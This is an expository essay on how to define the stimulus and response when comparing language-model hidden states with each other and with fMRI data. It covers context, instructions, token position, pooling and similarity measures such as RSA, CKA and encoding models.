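# Defining the stimulus and response for representational analysis of language models

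## Why a language model has no single response to a stimulus

Representational analysis is a family of methods for studying how a brain or a computer model organises a set of things, such as words, pictures or sentences. The analyst collects a list of numbers, called the response, for each thing, then compares the responses with one another or tests how well they predict some other measurement. The methods were developed in neuroscience, where an experimenter shows many stimuli and records the brain activity that follows each one. Researchers now also use them to compare language models with one another and with the human brain. Language models are neural networks that learn to predict missing or upcoming words from large amounts of text.

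The borrowed methods require one response per stimulus, but a language model computes a separate vector (an ordered list of numbers) for every piece of the text at every stage of processing. Most of these vectors also depend on the surrounding text. Researchers therefore have to choose which vector, or combination of vectors, represents the sentence.

### One response per stimulus in neuroscience

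Pereira, Lou and colleagues (2018), in *Toward a universal decoder of linguistic meaning from brain activation*, scanned people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) as they read 627 sentences, in 168 passages of three or four sentences each. Language-model researchers call the data set Pereira2018 and use it as a benchmark for how well a model's vectors predict brain activity.

Getting one fMRI response per sentence takes a lot of work. fMRI tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels, and the signal is noisy and spreads each event over time. Pereira and colleagues therefore showed each sentence for 4 seconds, left 4 seconds before the next, and had every participant read every passage three times. *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* averages the three readings, which leaves one number per voxel per sentence. According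 to *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, a commonly used version has ten participants, nine of whom read 384 of the sentences and six of whom read the other 243. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* arranges the data in two tables, one of 384 sentences by 12,155 voxels and one of 243 sentences by 8,031 voxels, where each row is the response to one sentence.

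*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* states the assumption that each stimulus "is associated with an activity pattern". Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, treat the pattern as a point in a space with one dimension per voxel or neuron. A set of stimuli then becomes a set of points, and the analyst can measure the distances between them.

The brain's response also depends partly on the analyst's choices. Kriegeskorte and Kievit leave open which region to use, and whether to describe a neuron by its spike count in a time window or by the time course of its activity. But the experiment fixes when the participant sees the sentence and which voxels the scanner samples, and repetition shows how much of the pattern is noise. A language model with fixed weights produces the same internal vectors every time it runs on the same text, apart from rounding,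 so the uncertainty is in how to define the response, and averaging over repetitions doesn't reduce it.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

An *item* is the word, sentence, passage or concept that the analyst wants to compare with others. The *input string* is the full text the model receives when the analyst presents the item, including any preceding text, instructions and special markers. A program called a tokenizer cuts the input string into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The tokens that belong to the item form the *target span*.

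Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Unraveling Syntax* (Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio, 2026) describes a typical small one. An embedding table gives each token a starting vector, to which the model adds a vector for the token's position. A stack of layers then updates the vectors, each layer in two steps. In the attention step, the model gathers information for each position by taking a weighted average over other positions, with weights it computes from the vectors. In the feed-forward step, a small network transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at each position into probabilities for the next token.

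The vector at one token position after one layer is a *hidden state*. For input string $s$ it can be written

$$h(\text{layer}, \text{position}; s), \quad \text{or } h(\ell, t; s) \text{ for short.}$$

Many studies count the embeddings as layer 0. At layer 0, each token's vector reflects only the token itself and, in some models, its position. From layer 1 on, the vector also reflects other tokens.

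Which other tokens depends on the type of model. *Causal* models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, apply a mask that sets the attention weight from any position to all later positions to zero. The hidden state at position $t$ then depends only on the tokens up to $t$:

$$h(\ell, t; s) = h(\ell, t; s_{1 \ldots t}).$$

*Bidirectional* models, such as Google's BERT, have no such mask, and every position draws on text on both sides.

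Lepori and McCoy (2020), in *Picking BERT's Brain*, illustrate the role of context with the verb "charged", which means different things in "The bull charged the man" and "The prosecutor charged the man". The embedding of "charged" is the same in both sentences, but its hidden states in later layers can differ, in causal and bidirectional models alike, because "bull" and "prosecutor" come before the verb. In "They charged the battery" and "They charged the suspect", the words that differ come after the verb, so a causal model computes identical hidden states for "charged" at every layer. An analyst who took the verb's vector as the response would find a distance of zero between two different meanings. The same procedure could separate them in BERT, which is bidirectional.

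### From many vectors to one

A sentence of 12 tokens in a model with 48 layers has 12 × 48 = 576 hidden states. Counting the embeddings as layer 0 makes it 588, and the start-of-text marker that many models put before the input adds another 49. An analyst can also average the hidden states over any run of one or more adjacent tokens. A 12-token sentence has 78 such runs, which gives 78 × 48 = 3,744 candidate responses across the 48 layers.

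All of this holds for one fixed input string. Adding a sentence before it can change all 576 hidden states. Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues (2019) found in *Blackbox meets blackbox* that BERT's arrangement of a story's words kept shifting with each additional sentence of context.

The analyst gets from this collection to a single *response vector* by applying some function $g$. For item $i$, with input string $s_i$ and target span $T_i$,

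$$r_i = g\big(\{\,h(\ell, t; s_i) : t \in T_i\,\}\big).$$

The function may select one hidden state or combine several, which is called *pooling*. The *extraction rule* is the full procedure, covering the input string, token positions, pooling and layer.

Published extraction rules vary considerably, even among studies with similar aims. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) compares a small GPT with brain scans, using the hidden state at the final token of each phrase or sentence, from the embeddings and both layers. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) also uses the last token, on the basis that only that position attends to the whole sequence. *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding* (2025) instead averages over all tokens to get a sentence vector. Lepori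 and McCoy used BERT's last-layer vector for a verb or a pronoun in two experiments. In their third, on whole sentences, they used the vector of a special token that BERT places before every input, which lies outside the target span. When the tokenizer splits a word into pieces, *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) and *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) both keep the vector of the last piece.

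Some studies use the brain data to choose how to define a model's response. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) reports, for each model, the layer that best predicts the recordings. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) selects the layer and pooling method together in the same way. Two models in the same results table may therefore have responses defined differently.

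The general theory of comparing networks does not address this step. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a representation as a matrix with one row per input, and suggests flattening the activations whenever a network produces a grid for an input instead of a vector. Flattening works for images of a fixed size but not for sentences, which vary in length. In the smaller version of BERT, each hidden state has 768 numbers, so a 12-token sentence flattens to 9,216 numbers and a 7-token sentence to 5,376, and the two rows do not fit into one matrix. Schulz and colleagues avoid the problem by treating every token position as a separate item. This suits a comparison of two models that share a tokenizer, but the sentence is no longer the unit of analysis.

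### What the comparison methods compute

Given an extraction rule, the response vectors of $n$ items form a table $R$ with one row per item. Three methods for working with such tables recur in the literature.

**Representational similarity analysis (RSA).** A *dissimilarity matrix* lists the distance between the response vectors of every pair of items, and its use is to show which items a system treats as alike. The distance may be Euclidean, or one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors, or one minus their correlation. For the 384 sentences of the larger Pereira2018 experiment the matrix holds 384 × 383 / 2 = 73,536 distinct values. RSA correlates two such matrices for the same items. As *ReSi* (2024) writes it, with $v$ standing for the operation that lists the entries below the diagonal,

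$$\text{RSA}(R, R') = \text{corr}\big(v(D), v(D')\big).$$

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed representational similarity analysis to test whether two systems arrange the items in the same way. Nobody knows which unit of a model corresponds to which voxel, so the method compares distances between items, which does not require that pairing. A model with 768 dimensions can then be compared directly with a brain region with thousands of voxels.

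**Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA).** This is a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two layers or two models represent the same items. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing neural networks. The analyst first centers both tables, by subtracting from each column its mean over the items. With $X$ and $Y$ for the centered tables,

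$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator equals the sum, over all pairs of items, of the dot product in one system times the dot product in the other. Linear CKA is therefore the cosine between two item-by-item similarity matrices, which makes it a close relative of RSA. Centering matters for language models because their hidden states tend to share a common direction, and without it that shared part could dominate every dot product.

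**Encoding models.** An encoding model is a regression that predicts measured responses from response vectors, and its use is to test how much of the brain's activity a model's vectors can account for. Let $V$ be the table of voxel responses. Ridge regression, a common choice, finds the weights $B$ that minimise

$$\|V - RB\|_F^2 + \lambda \|B\|_F^2.$$

The second term penalises large weights, and the analyst tunes its strength $\lambda$ on part of the data. The analyst then predicts the responses to sentences not used in the fit and correlates the predictions with the measured responses. This correlation is the model's *neural predictivity*. *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* calls this kind of correlation a "brain score".

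The methods differ in what they ignore. A measure is *invariant* to a change if the change leaves the score as it was.

| Method | Changes to the response vectors that leave the score as it was | Changes that can alter it |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, Euclidean distance | rotation; uniform scaling; adding one constant vector to every response | stretching some directions more than others |
| RSA, cosine distance | rotation; rescaling any single response vector | adding a constant vector; uneven stretching |
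| Linear CKA | rotation; uniform scaling; adding a constant vector | uneven stretching |
| Encoding model, no penalty | any invertible linear map; adding a constant vector, if the model has an intercept | loss of information |
| Encoding model, ridge | rotation; uniform scaling, if the analyst retunes $\lambda$; adding a constant vector, if the model has an unpenalised intercept | uneven stretching, through the penalty |

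According to Kriegeskorte and Kievit, correlation distance disregards the overall level of activation, meaning the average over voxels or units. This average depends on the axes the units define, so a general rotation can change the distance, although reordering the units does not.

A single dimension with very large variation across items can determine the linear CKA score. Suppose a table has two centered, uncorrelated columns with equal variance, and a copy of it makes one column ten times larger. The two tables contain the same information, and a regression without a penalty would predict equally well from either. Yet linear CKA between them is 101 / (√2 × √10,001), or about 0.71. With 100 such columns, the score approaches 0.1 as one of them is stretched further.

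Kornblith and colleagues prove that a score that ignores every invertible linear map is useless when the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are items, because it then gives the same value for any two tables of full rank. Pereira2018 is well inside this range, since even the smaller BERT has 768 dimensions and the two experiments have only 384 and 243 sentences. Encoding models have the same problem. With 768 predictors and 384 sentences, a regression without a penalty can fit the training data perfectly from almost any set of vectors, so researchers add the ridge penalty and score only held-out sentences.

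None of these invariances covers a change of extraction rule. Switching from the last token to the mean over tokens, or from layer 20 to layer 30, generally changes the response vectors in ways other than rotation or rescaling, so the score can go up or down. The analyst therefore has to choose what text the model reads along with the item, which tokens and layer to take the hidden states from, and how to pool the states if there are several tokens. The distance measure then determines which properties of the resulting vectors affect the comparison. For brain recordings, the analyst also has to match each scan with particular tokens, because a single scan may span several words.

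## The stimulus: what text the model reads

An experimenter who shows someone a sentence controls only part of what shapes the response, which also depends on what the person has just read, what they remember, and what they think the task is. A language model has none of this context unless the analyst puts it in the input string, so the same item can appear in many different input strings.

### When two presentations count as the same stimulus

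Under a strict definition, two presentations are the same stimulus when their input strings match token for token. For causal models, the strings need to match only up to the end of the target span, since later text does not affect the span's hidden states.

Under the strict definition, each condition is a new stimulus, so analysts can't ask how a model represents one sentence under different conditions. Most therefore use a looser definition, under which two presentations are the same stimulus if they contain the same item. This assumes that the effect of the surrounding text is irrelevant to the question. Neuroscientists assume something similar when they average a participant's responses to three readings of a sentence. By the third session, the participant has already read the sentence twice, and averaging treats the effect of those earlier readings as noise. In a language model, the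 difference between the responses to two input strings is a repeatable effect of the text. Averaging reduces it only if it varies unsystematically across input strings.

Even the baseline condition of a brain comparison can fail the strict test. In *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, Kauf and colleagues (2024) ran the Pereira2018 sentences through GPT2-xl, the largest GPT-2 model, after putting every word in lower case and removing all punctuation inside the sentences except hyphens and apostrophes. They did this to match the study's scrambled sentences, in which a comma has no proper place. The participants in the scanner had read the ordinary versions, so anyone who accepts this baseline is already using the looser definition.

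### One word in several contexts

Suppose an analyst gives a model the word "bank" alone, in "They tied the boat to a tree on the bank", and in "She took out a loan from the bank". The analyst has presented one item three times if the item is the written word. If the item is a meaning, the two sentences present different items, and it is unclear which meaning the word presents when it appears alone.

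Older word vectors could not make this distinction. Methods such as word2vec and GloVe learn one fixed vector per written word from the words that tend to occur near it. Loureiro, Jorge and Camacho-Collados (2021), in *LMMS Reloaded*, describe the problem, which researchers call the meaning conflation deficiency. "Mouse", for example, gets a single vector for the rodent and the computer device. This also distorts distances between other words. Euclidean distance obeys the triangle inequality,

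$$d(\text{rat}, \text{keyboard}) \le d(\text{rat}, \text{mouse}) + d(\text{mouse}, \text{keyboard}).$$

If "mouse" lies 0.2 from both "rat" and "keyboard", those two words can be at most 0.4 apart, however unrelated they are. A dissimilarity matrix of written words can contain this kind of error wherever a word has several meanings.

Contextual hidden states can distinguish a word's senses only if the input contains context. When the whole input is "bank", the text doesn't show which sense is meant, and the hidden state presumably reflects a mixture of senses weighted towards the more common one. An isolated word is also at or next to the first position of the input, where hidden states behave unusually for reasons that have little to do with the word.

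People's responses to a word depend on context too. In *SCRIBE*, Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) asked 921 participants to rate, from 0 to 6, how strongly various properties apply to various words. Their example is "knife", which may suggest harm in "he cut himself with a knife" but a neutral tool in "he chopped vegetables with a knife". Across 323 pairs of a word and a property, the average rating was 3.23 for the word alone, 2.67 in sentences meant to weaken the association, and 4.23 in sentences meant to strengthen it. A language model wrote these sentences to shift the ratings, so the shifts in ordinary text are probably smaller.

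Participants also agreed more about isolated words. The reliability of an average over eight raters was 0.84 for words alone, compared with 0.74 and 0.72 for words in the two kinds of sentence. Presenting words alone therefore makes the ratings more reliable, and the analyst doesn't have to choose a context. But these ratings measure something different from the meaning of the word in use. An analyst who compares them with a model's vectors for the same words in sentences has given the participants and the model different stimuli.

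### Averaging over contexts

Another option is to present the item in several sentences and average the response vectors. With $K$ input strings $s_{i1}, \ldots, s_{iK}$ for item $i$,

$$\bar r_i = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} r(s_{ik}).$$

Loureiro and colleagues use this method to get one vector per word sense. They take sentences in which annotators have marked the sense of each word, and average the hidden states of all the occurrences that share a sense. The senses come from WordNet, a database with 206,949 senses for 147,306 words and expressions. To test such vectors, researchers assign each new occurrence of an ambiguous word the sense whose average is closest to its hidden state. With BERT's hidden states, this rule did better than earlier systems built specifically to tell senses apart, so the averages evidently keep what distinguishes one sense from another.

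A short derivation shows what averaging does to a dissimilarity matrix. Write the response vector for item $i$ in sentence $k$ as $\mu_i + e_{ik}$, where $\mu_i$ is the item's mean over all the sentences the analyst might have drawn and $e_{ik}$ is the effect of this particular sentence. If the analyst draws $K$ sentences independently for each item, the expected squared Euclidean distance between two averages is

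$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar r_i - \bar r_j\|^2 = \|\mu_i - \mu_j\|^2 + \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}{K},$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the mean squared length of $e_{ik}$. With one sentence per item, the accidents of the chosen sentences enter every distance at full strength. Ten sentences cut that contribution to a tenth. The analyst can also put every item into the same set of carrier sentences, such as "He was thinking about the ...". Whatever part of the context effect is common to all items then cancels when the analyst subtracts one average from another.

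Averaging causes trouble when the sentences disagree about what the item is. If a share $p$ of the sentences use "bank" in the financial sense, the mean is

$$\mu_{\text{bank}} = p\,\mu_{\text{money}} + (1-p)\,\mu_{\text{river}}.$$

If nine in ten occurrences of "bank" in a corpus are financial, the average vector lies a tenth of the way from the money sense to the river sense. A corpus of travel writing would give a different average. The average may not be near the vector of any actual occurrence of the word. Two studies that both average "over contexts" can report different distances for the same written word because they drew their sentences from different sources. The choice of corpus matters much less for a concept with one settled meaning, or for a single sense of an ambiguous word.

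### Instructions as part of the stimulus

Analysts who work with chat models often put an instruction before the item, such as a request to classify or summarise it. Under the looser definition, the item is the same stimulus with or without the instruction. Whether that is reasonable depends on how the instruction affects the response vectors.

An instruction can change a sentence vector in two ways. If the analyst pools over the whole input string, the instruction's own tokens enter the average. The instruction can also change the hidden states of the item's tokens through attention, though in a causal model this happens only if the instruction comes before the item.

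The effect of pooling over the whole string is easy to calculate for a causal model. The hidden states of an instruction at the start of the input are the same for every item, because nothing that differs comes before them. Let $a$ be their mean, $m$ the number of instruction tokens, $n_i$ the number of item tokens and $b_i$ the mean hidden state of the item. The mean over the whole string is

$$\frac{m\,a + n_i\,b_i}{m + n_i}.$$

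With a 12-token instruction, $a$ makes up 75 percent of the vector for a 4-token item and 25 percent for a 36-token item. Short items end up close together because the shared instruction makes up more of their vectors. The analyst can prevent this by pooling over only the target span, but the instruction still affects the target tokens' vectors through attention.

In *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025) measured how instructions affect the information in sentence vectors. They used BERT, RoBERTa (a variant of BERT with longer training) and GPT-2, with datasets for toxicity, sentiment, news topics and inference between sentences. They put each text into 26 templates. One left the text unchanged, twenty added an instruction for one of the four tasks, and five added random words, such as "Spiky hospital aspiring tooth scale?", in front of the text. For each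 template, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the correct label from the vector. They expected relevant instructions to make the labels easier to predict, and irrelevant ones to have no effect or make them harder to predict.

The results did not follow this pattern. On the toxicity and sentiment datasets, BERT's vectors generally improved with any added text, even random words, while GPT-2's got worse throughout. On news topics, even the relevant instruction did not significantly improve BERT's vectors. For inference between sentences, most templates made little difference, except at BERT's last layer on one dataset, where most instructions lowered the score but the relevant one did not. Results were just as irregular on a second measure, based on how well clusters of vectors match the labels.

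Two further experiments help to locate the effect. In one, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy averaged only the text's tokens, leaving out the instruction's. The scores changed slightly and remained just as unpredictable. In the other, they computed a vector for the instruction separately and averaged it with the vector of the plain text. The scores on the toxicity data barely changed, staying between 60.47 and 60.49 for BERT's last layer whatever the instruction. Mixing in one fixed vector only shifts and shrinks the whole set of responses, which doesn't affect RSA with Euclidean distance or linear CKA, though it can alter cosine distances. An instruction can rearrange the items only if it acts inside the model and affects each text differently.

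These models date from 2018 and 2019, and none was trained to follow instructions. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy caution that larger, instruction-tuned models may behave differently. The probe is also an indirect measure here, because it tests whether a boundary can separate the labels, and the distances between items can change a great deal without removing that boundary. The study does establish that instructions, and even random words, change the vectors in ways nobody could predict from their meaning. An analyst who uses an instruction should therefore apply the same one to every item, and should treat results from another instruction as results for another stimulus. Many chat models are also designed for input with special markers around the user's message, and the analyst should treat these markers the same way.

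### Representational stability analysis

An analyst can measure how much a change in the input string rearranges the items by comparing the same model's representations with and without the change. Abnar and colleagues introduced this six-step procedure, called representational stability analysis, in 2019 and used it to study the effect of the amount of preceding text.

1. Choose the items. Abnar and colleagues took the words of a chapter from a Harry Potter novel, in four blocks of 1,411 to 1,853 words.
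2. Fix a context length $c$, counted in sentences. At $c = 0$ the model reads the target word alone. At $c = 1$ it also reads the earlier words of the same sentence, and at $c = 3$ the two sentences before that as well.
3. Run the model once for each word and keep the word's vector from one layer $\ell$.
4. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of words, which gives a matrix $S_{\ell,c}$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with a different context length $c'$.
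6. Correlate the two matrices.

The resulting score is

$$\text{stability}_\ell(c, c') = \text{corr}\big(v(S_{\ell,c}),\, v(S_{\ell,c'})\big),$$

where $v$ again lists the entries below the diagonal. A score of 1 means that the extra text left the relative similarities of the words as they were. The individual vectors may still have moved, as long as they moved together.

Two of the models, GoogleLM and ELMo, are long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), an older design that processes text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. In both, the first layer was less sensitive to context than the second, and text from more than three sentences back made almost no further difference. Abnar and colleagues suggest that the first layer handles local context and the second handles broader context. The third model, BERT, links all positions directly instead of carrying a running summary,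 and its word similarities kept changing as more context was added. Unlike in the LSTMs, its first layer was more sensitive to context than its last.

Part of BERT's result may come from position. Adding sentences in front of a word moves it later in the input, so BERT adds a different position vector to it. The LSTMs have no position vectors. In BERT, the comparison therefore changes both the preceding text and the word's position, and the position vector enters before the first layer, where the sensitivity was greatest. A control with meaningless filler of the same length would separate their effects.

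The analysis shows that the models of 2019 differed in how they used context, as did layers within a single model. None of the tested models was a causal transformer, the design behind most current language models, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The procedure still applies, and it works for anything the analyst can vary in the input string, including instructions. It needs no brain data.

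Stability is also not direct evidence that a context is the right one. Abnar and colleagues compared the same models with fMRI scans of eight people reading the chapter. For BERT's last layer and GoogleLM's second layer, a longer context made the match with the brain slightly worse. All the correlations were low, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion.

### How preceding text changes encoding fits

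A year earlier, Jain and Huth (2018), in *Incorporating Context into Language Encoding Models for fMRI*, had found that context improves encoding models. Six people listened to eleven stories from a radio programme, about 23,800 words in total. Jain and Huth trained a three-layer LSTM on Reddit comments, then computed vectors for each story word with 0 to 19 preceding words in the input. Twenty context lengths and three layers gave 60 encoding models, which they tested on a ten-minute story outside the training data.

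Predictions improved with context length in every layer and levelled off after 10 to 15 words. Without context, layer 1 outperformed the fixed word vectors that had previously given the best results, and it improved only modestly as context grew. Layer 2 was no better than the fixed vectors without context, but it improved sharply with a single preceding word and was the best layer from then on. Layer 3 started out worse than the fixed vectors and gained the most from context.

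The plateau may reflect the network more than the brain. Jain and Huth trained the LSTM on 20-word sequences, and its ability to predict the next word levelled off in much the same way.

They also tested whether the content of the context matters. In one version they replaced the preceding words with random ones. In another they gave each word the context of a different occurrence of the same word in the stories, so that "dog" in "this is my dog" might get the context from "I saw the dog". Both versions predicted worse than the one that used the context the participants had heard.

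For sentences, the main evidence comes from Kauf and colleagues. They computed GPT2-xl's vectors for the Pereira2018 sentences twice, once from each sentence alone and once with the earlier sentences of its passage in front. They did the same for altered versions of the text, including scrambled sentences, sentences without their nouns and verbs, and lists of random words. They fitted the regression either to vectors of intact sentences or to vectors of altered ones, and tested it on vectors of altered ones in both cases.

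Context raised neural predictivity by an average of 0.06 in the first training design and 0.14 in the second. For intact sentences, the score rose from about 0.26 without context to about 0.35 with it. This is a large effect, given that Kauf and colleagues estimated that noise in the data should limit scores to 0.32. The relative standing of the 18 text conditions changed much less. Their patterns of scores correlated at 0.84 on average across the four combinations of training design and context, and the lowest correlation between any two combinations was 0.63. The choice of context therefore matters much more for conclusions about how brain-like a model is overall than for conclusions about which kinds of alteration reduce the fit most.

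Yamashita, Kubo and Nishimoto (2025), in *Conversational content is organized across multiple timescales in the brain*, scanned eight Japanese speakers while they talked freely with an experimenter. They computed vectors from a Japanese GPT model with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds of preceding speech in the input. In their main analysis, which used separate vectors for what the participant said and heard, accuracy rose with context length and then fell. Contexts of 1 to 4 seconds worked best for the participant's own speech, and contexts of 16 to 32 seconds worked best for the experimenter's.

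Yamashita and colleagues also tried a single set of vectors from the combined transcript of both speakers. Context length then had no significant effect, and predictions were slightly worse than with separate vectors for each speaker. The combined transcript is closer to what the participant experienced, so this is weak evidence that a more faithful input string doesn't always give a better fit. But the separate analysis gave the regression a full set of features for each speaker, and the extra features may explain some of its advantage.

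*SCRIBE*, from October 2026, has the most detailed comparison of context lengths so far. Kolling and colleagues asked four language models to rate each content word of a story on 65 properties, such as colour, movement and pleasantness. They used these ratings, rather than hidden states, to predict the fMRI responses of seven listeners. The input contained either the word alone, the 3, 5, 10 or 50 tokens before it, or the whole story up to that point. The table gives the average correlation with the brain data, divided by the highest correlation that noise allows.

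| Model that rated the words | No context | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 50 tokens | All preceding text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.144 | 0.154 | 0.159 | 0.163 | 0.157 | 0.140 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.141 | 0.153 | 0.159 | 0.174 | 0.164 | 0.135 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.147 | 0.166 | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.171 | 0.145 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.140 | 0.157 | 0.169 | 0.180 | 0.169 | 0.157 |

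Ten tokens of context gave the best result for all four models, a significant gain of 13 to 29 percent over no context. Beyond ten tokens the averages fall, although Kolling and colleagues describe the gains as levelling off. With all the preceding text, three of the four models did worse than with no context.

This result doesn't show that the brain uses only ten tokens of context, because the models had to answer a question about one word, and a long story in the input may have made them worse at the task. The largest model lost the least, which fits this explanation. Hidden states might behave differently. Kolling and colleagues tested the hidden states of Llama 2 7B and found a score of 0.239 for layer 15, against 0.119 for layer 0, where the vectors contain no context. But the two layers differ in more than context, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain comes from the preceding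 text.

### Whether the model should read what the participants read

Many researchers choose the input string by copying what the experiment's participants were given. Kauf and colleagues, for example, treated each model like a participant and gave it the sentences of a passage in order. The argument for this has four premises.

1. The brain's response to an item depends on what the person read or heard before it.
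2. A model's response vector also depends on the preceding text, if the input string contains any.
3. The two systems use that text in similar enough ways for the change in the vector to match the change in the brain.
4. A comparison is fair only if both systems get the same input, since otherwise a difference in input can pass for a difference in how they represent the item.

The input string should therefore contain what the participants had read before the item.

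There is good evidence that context affects both people and models, but it is harder to establish that they use it alike, or to say what "the same input" means. According to research on human memory cited by Kauf and colleagues, people extract the meaning of what they read and soon forget the exact words. A transformer can attend to every earlier token in its input. If someone is ten minutes into a story, an input string with all ten minutes matches what the person has heard, but it gives the model far more detail than the person still remembers. A shorter input may be closer to what is available to the listener at that moment, although it leaves out the gist of everything earlier.

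Kauf and colleagues note that some studies suggest the brain regions specialised for language deal mostly with the current sentence, while a different network keeps track of the longer story. If so, vectors computed without context might match recordings from the language regions better than vectors computed with it. The right amount of context would then depend on which brain regions the analyst studies.

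Behavioural evidence suggests that people retain something useful over longer stretches of text. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, had fifty people guess each of the 5,113 words in a podcast transcript in turn. The correlation between each word's predictability for people and for GPT-2 was 0.46 when GPT-2 had two words of context. It rose to 0.79 at about a hundred words, then levelled off. The participants could see only the last ten words on the screen, so whatever they used from further back came from memory.

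The result is less decisive than it looks, because a longer context also makes GPT-2 better at the task, and two good guessers tend to agree even if they rely on different information. The measure also covers only the model's predictions, not whether its hidden states come to resemble brain activity. Still, the result is evidence against cutting the context to a sentence or less on the grounds that people forget exact wording.

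Including context improves encoding fits, but this doesn't settle the matter in its favour, because the improvement can have another source. Kauf and colleagues replaced every word of the passages with random words and used these lists for both training and testing, with the earlier lists as context. The vectors predicted the brain responses unexpectedly well, as did vectors from random sentences, even though neither kind of text contained anything about the sentence the participant had read.

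This is probably because the lists from one passage share text. Kauf and colleagues assigned sentences to the training and test sets individually, so a passage's second sentence could be in one set and its third in the other. The input string for the third list contains the second list, so their vectors resemble each other. The brain responses to neighbouring sentences also resemble each other, because the topic is the same and the fMRI signal changes slowly. The regression can then use the shared random words to identify the passage. A control that replaced every word in the data with the same word scored near chance, which supports this explanation, because the regression cannot tell passages apart from such text.

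When Kauf and colleagues kept each passage entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, the random lists no longer predicted anything. The score for real sentences with context also fell, from about 0.35 to about 0.10. Shared text is probably not the main cause of that drop, because sentences without any context had still reached 0.26 under the original split. The stricter split also requires the regression to make predictions about topics it has never seen. But the average gain of 0.14 from context includes the inflated scores for random text, so it overstates how much context contributes to a sentence's representation.

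This problem is less severe in the studies of continuous speech. Jain and Huth, and Kolling and colleagues, both tested on a story that was absent from the training data, and Yamashita and colleagues tested on a separate scanning session. A moderate amount of context still improved the predictions, and in Jain and Huth's data the true context gave better predictions than a borrowed one of the same length. These results support including some preceding text, but they give much less support to including all of it, because the gains stopped or reversed somewhere between ten words and half a minute of speech.

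An analyst with a new data set can reasonably start by giving the model the same text the participants read, but the resulting score needs a baseline. Kauf and colleagues recommend replacing the stimuli with random sentences or word lists as a routine control. Running the items without context, and again with another item's context, would also show how much of the score depends on the text the participants actually read.

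## Token position: where in the text the response is read

After settling on the input string, the analyst has to choose which token's hidden state to read. A sentence vector might come from the first word, the last word, the final period or a special marker. These positions can give very different vectors in the same model and layer.

### What each position can reflect

In a causal model, later text never affects a token's hidden states, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole sentence. The first word is a poor place to read the response. If an analyst presents 100 sentences that begin with "The", one at a time, and reads the response at that word, the distance is exactly zero for all 4,950 pairs.

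In a bidirectional model, even the vectors at "The" would differ, which is why BERT's opening marker can serve as a sentence vector. An opening marker in a causal model would have the same vector for every sentence.

| Position read | Causal model | Bidirectional model |
|---|---|---|
| Marker at the start of the input | identical for every input | can reflect the whole input |
| First word of the item | reflects that word and any text before the item | can reflect the whole input |
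| Last token of the item | can reflect the whole item and any text before it | can reflect the whole input |

In a causal model, the hidden state at the last token can reflect the whole sentence, but not necessarily evenly. It starts from that token's embedding, and training favors information that helps predict the next token. Two sentences on different subjects that both end in "table" may therefore have more similar hidden states at that word than their meanings justify. The usual alternative is to average the hidden states over tokens.

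### Words split into several tokens

The same asymmetry applies inside a word. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren et al., 2024) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a tokenizer might split into "un", "h" and "appiness". In a causal model, the vector at "un" is the same for every word that begins with that token after the same preceding text. The last token is the first position where the vector can reflect the whole word.

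Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the vector at a word's last token distinguishes words from nonwords. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, keeping typical endings at the end. They then classified each vector as word or nonword by its four nearest neighbours. In Llama 2 7B, accuracy at the last token was near chance in the first layers and reached 89 percent at layer 13. At the second-to-last token of longer words, it reached only 61 percent. The causal mask explains much of this gap, since the second-to-last position has no information about how the word ends.

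In a second experiment, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the last piece's hidden state into a prompt designed to make the model repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the correct word in up to 64 percent of cases. For about 23 percent of the words, no layer's vector produced the correct word. The model may still represent some of those words in a form that this prompt can't recover, but reading the last piece doesn't guarantee a vector for the whole word.

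To study how a model combines the pieces of a word, Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, took words that normally form one token and split them into several. They then compared the last piece's vector with the intact word's vector near the end of the network. In Llama 2 7B, the cosine similarity was 0.94 for "folder" split after "fo", but 0.51 for "food" split in the same place. The model successfully combined "ad" and "vanced" into "advanced". When the word was split into "advance" and "d", however, the model predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

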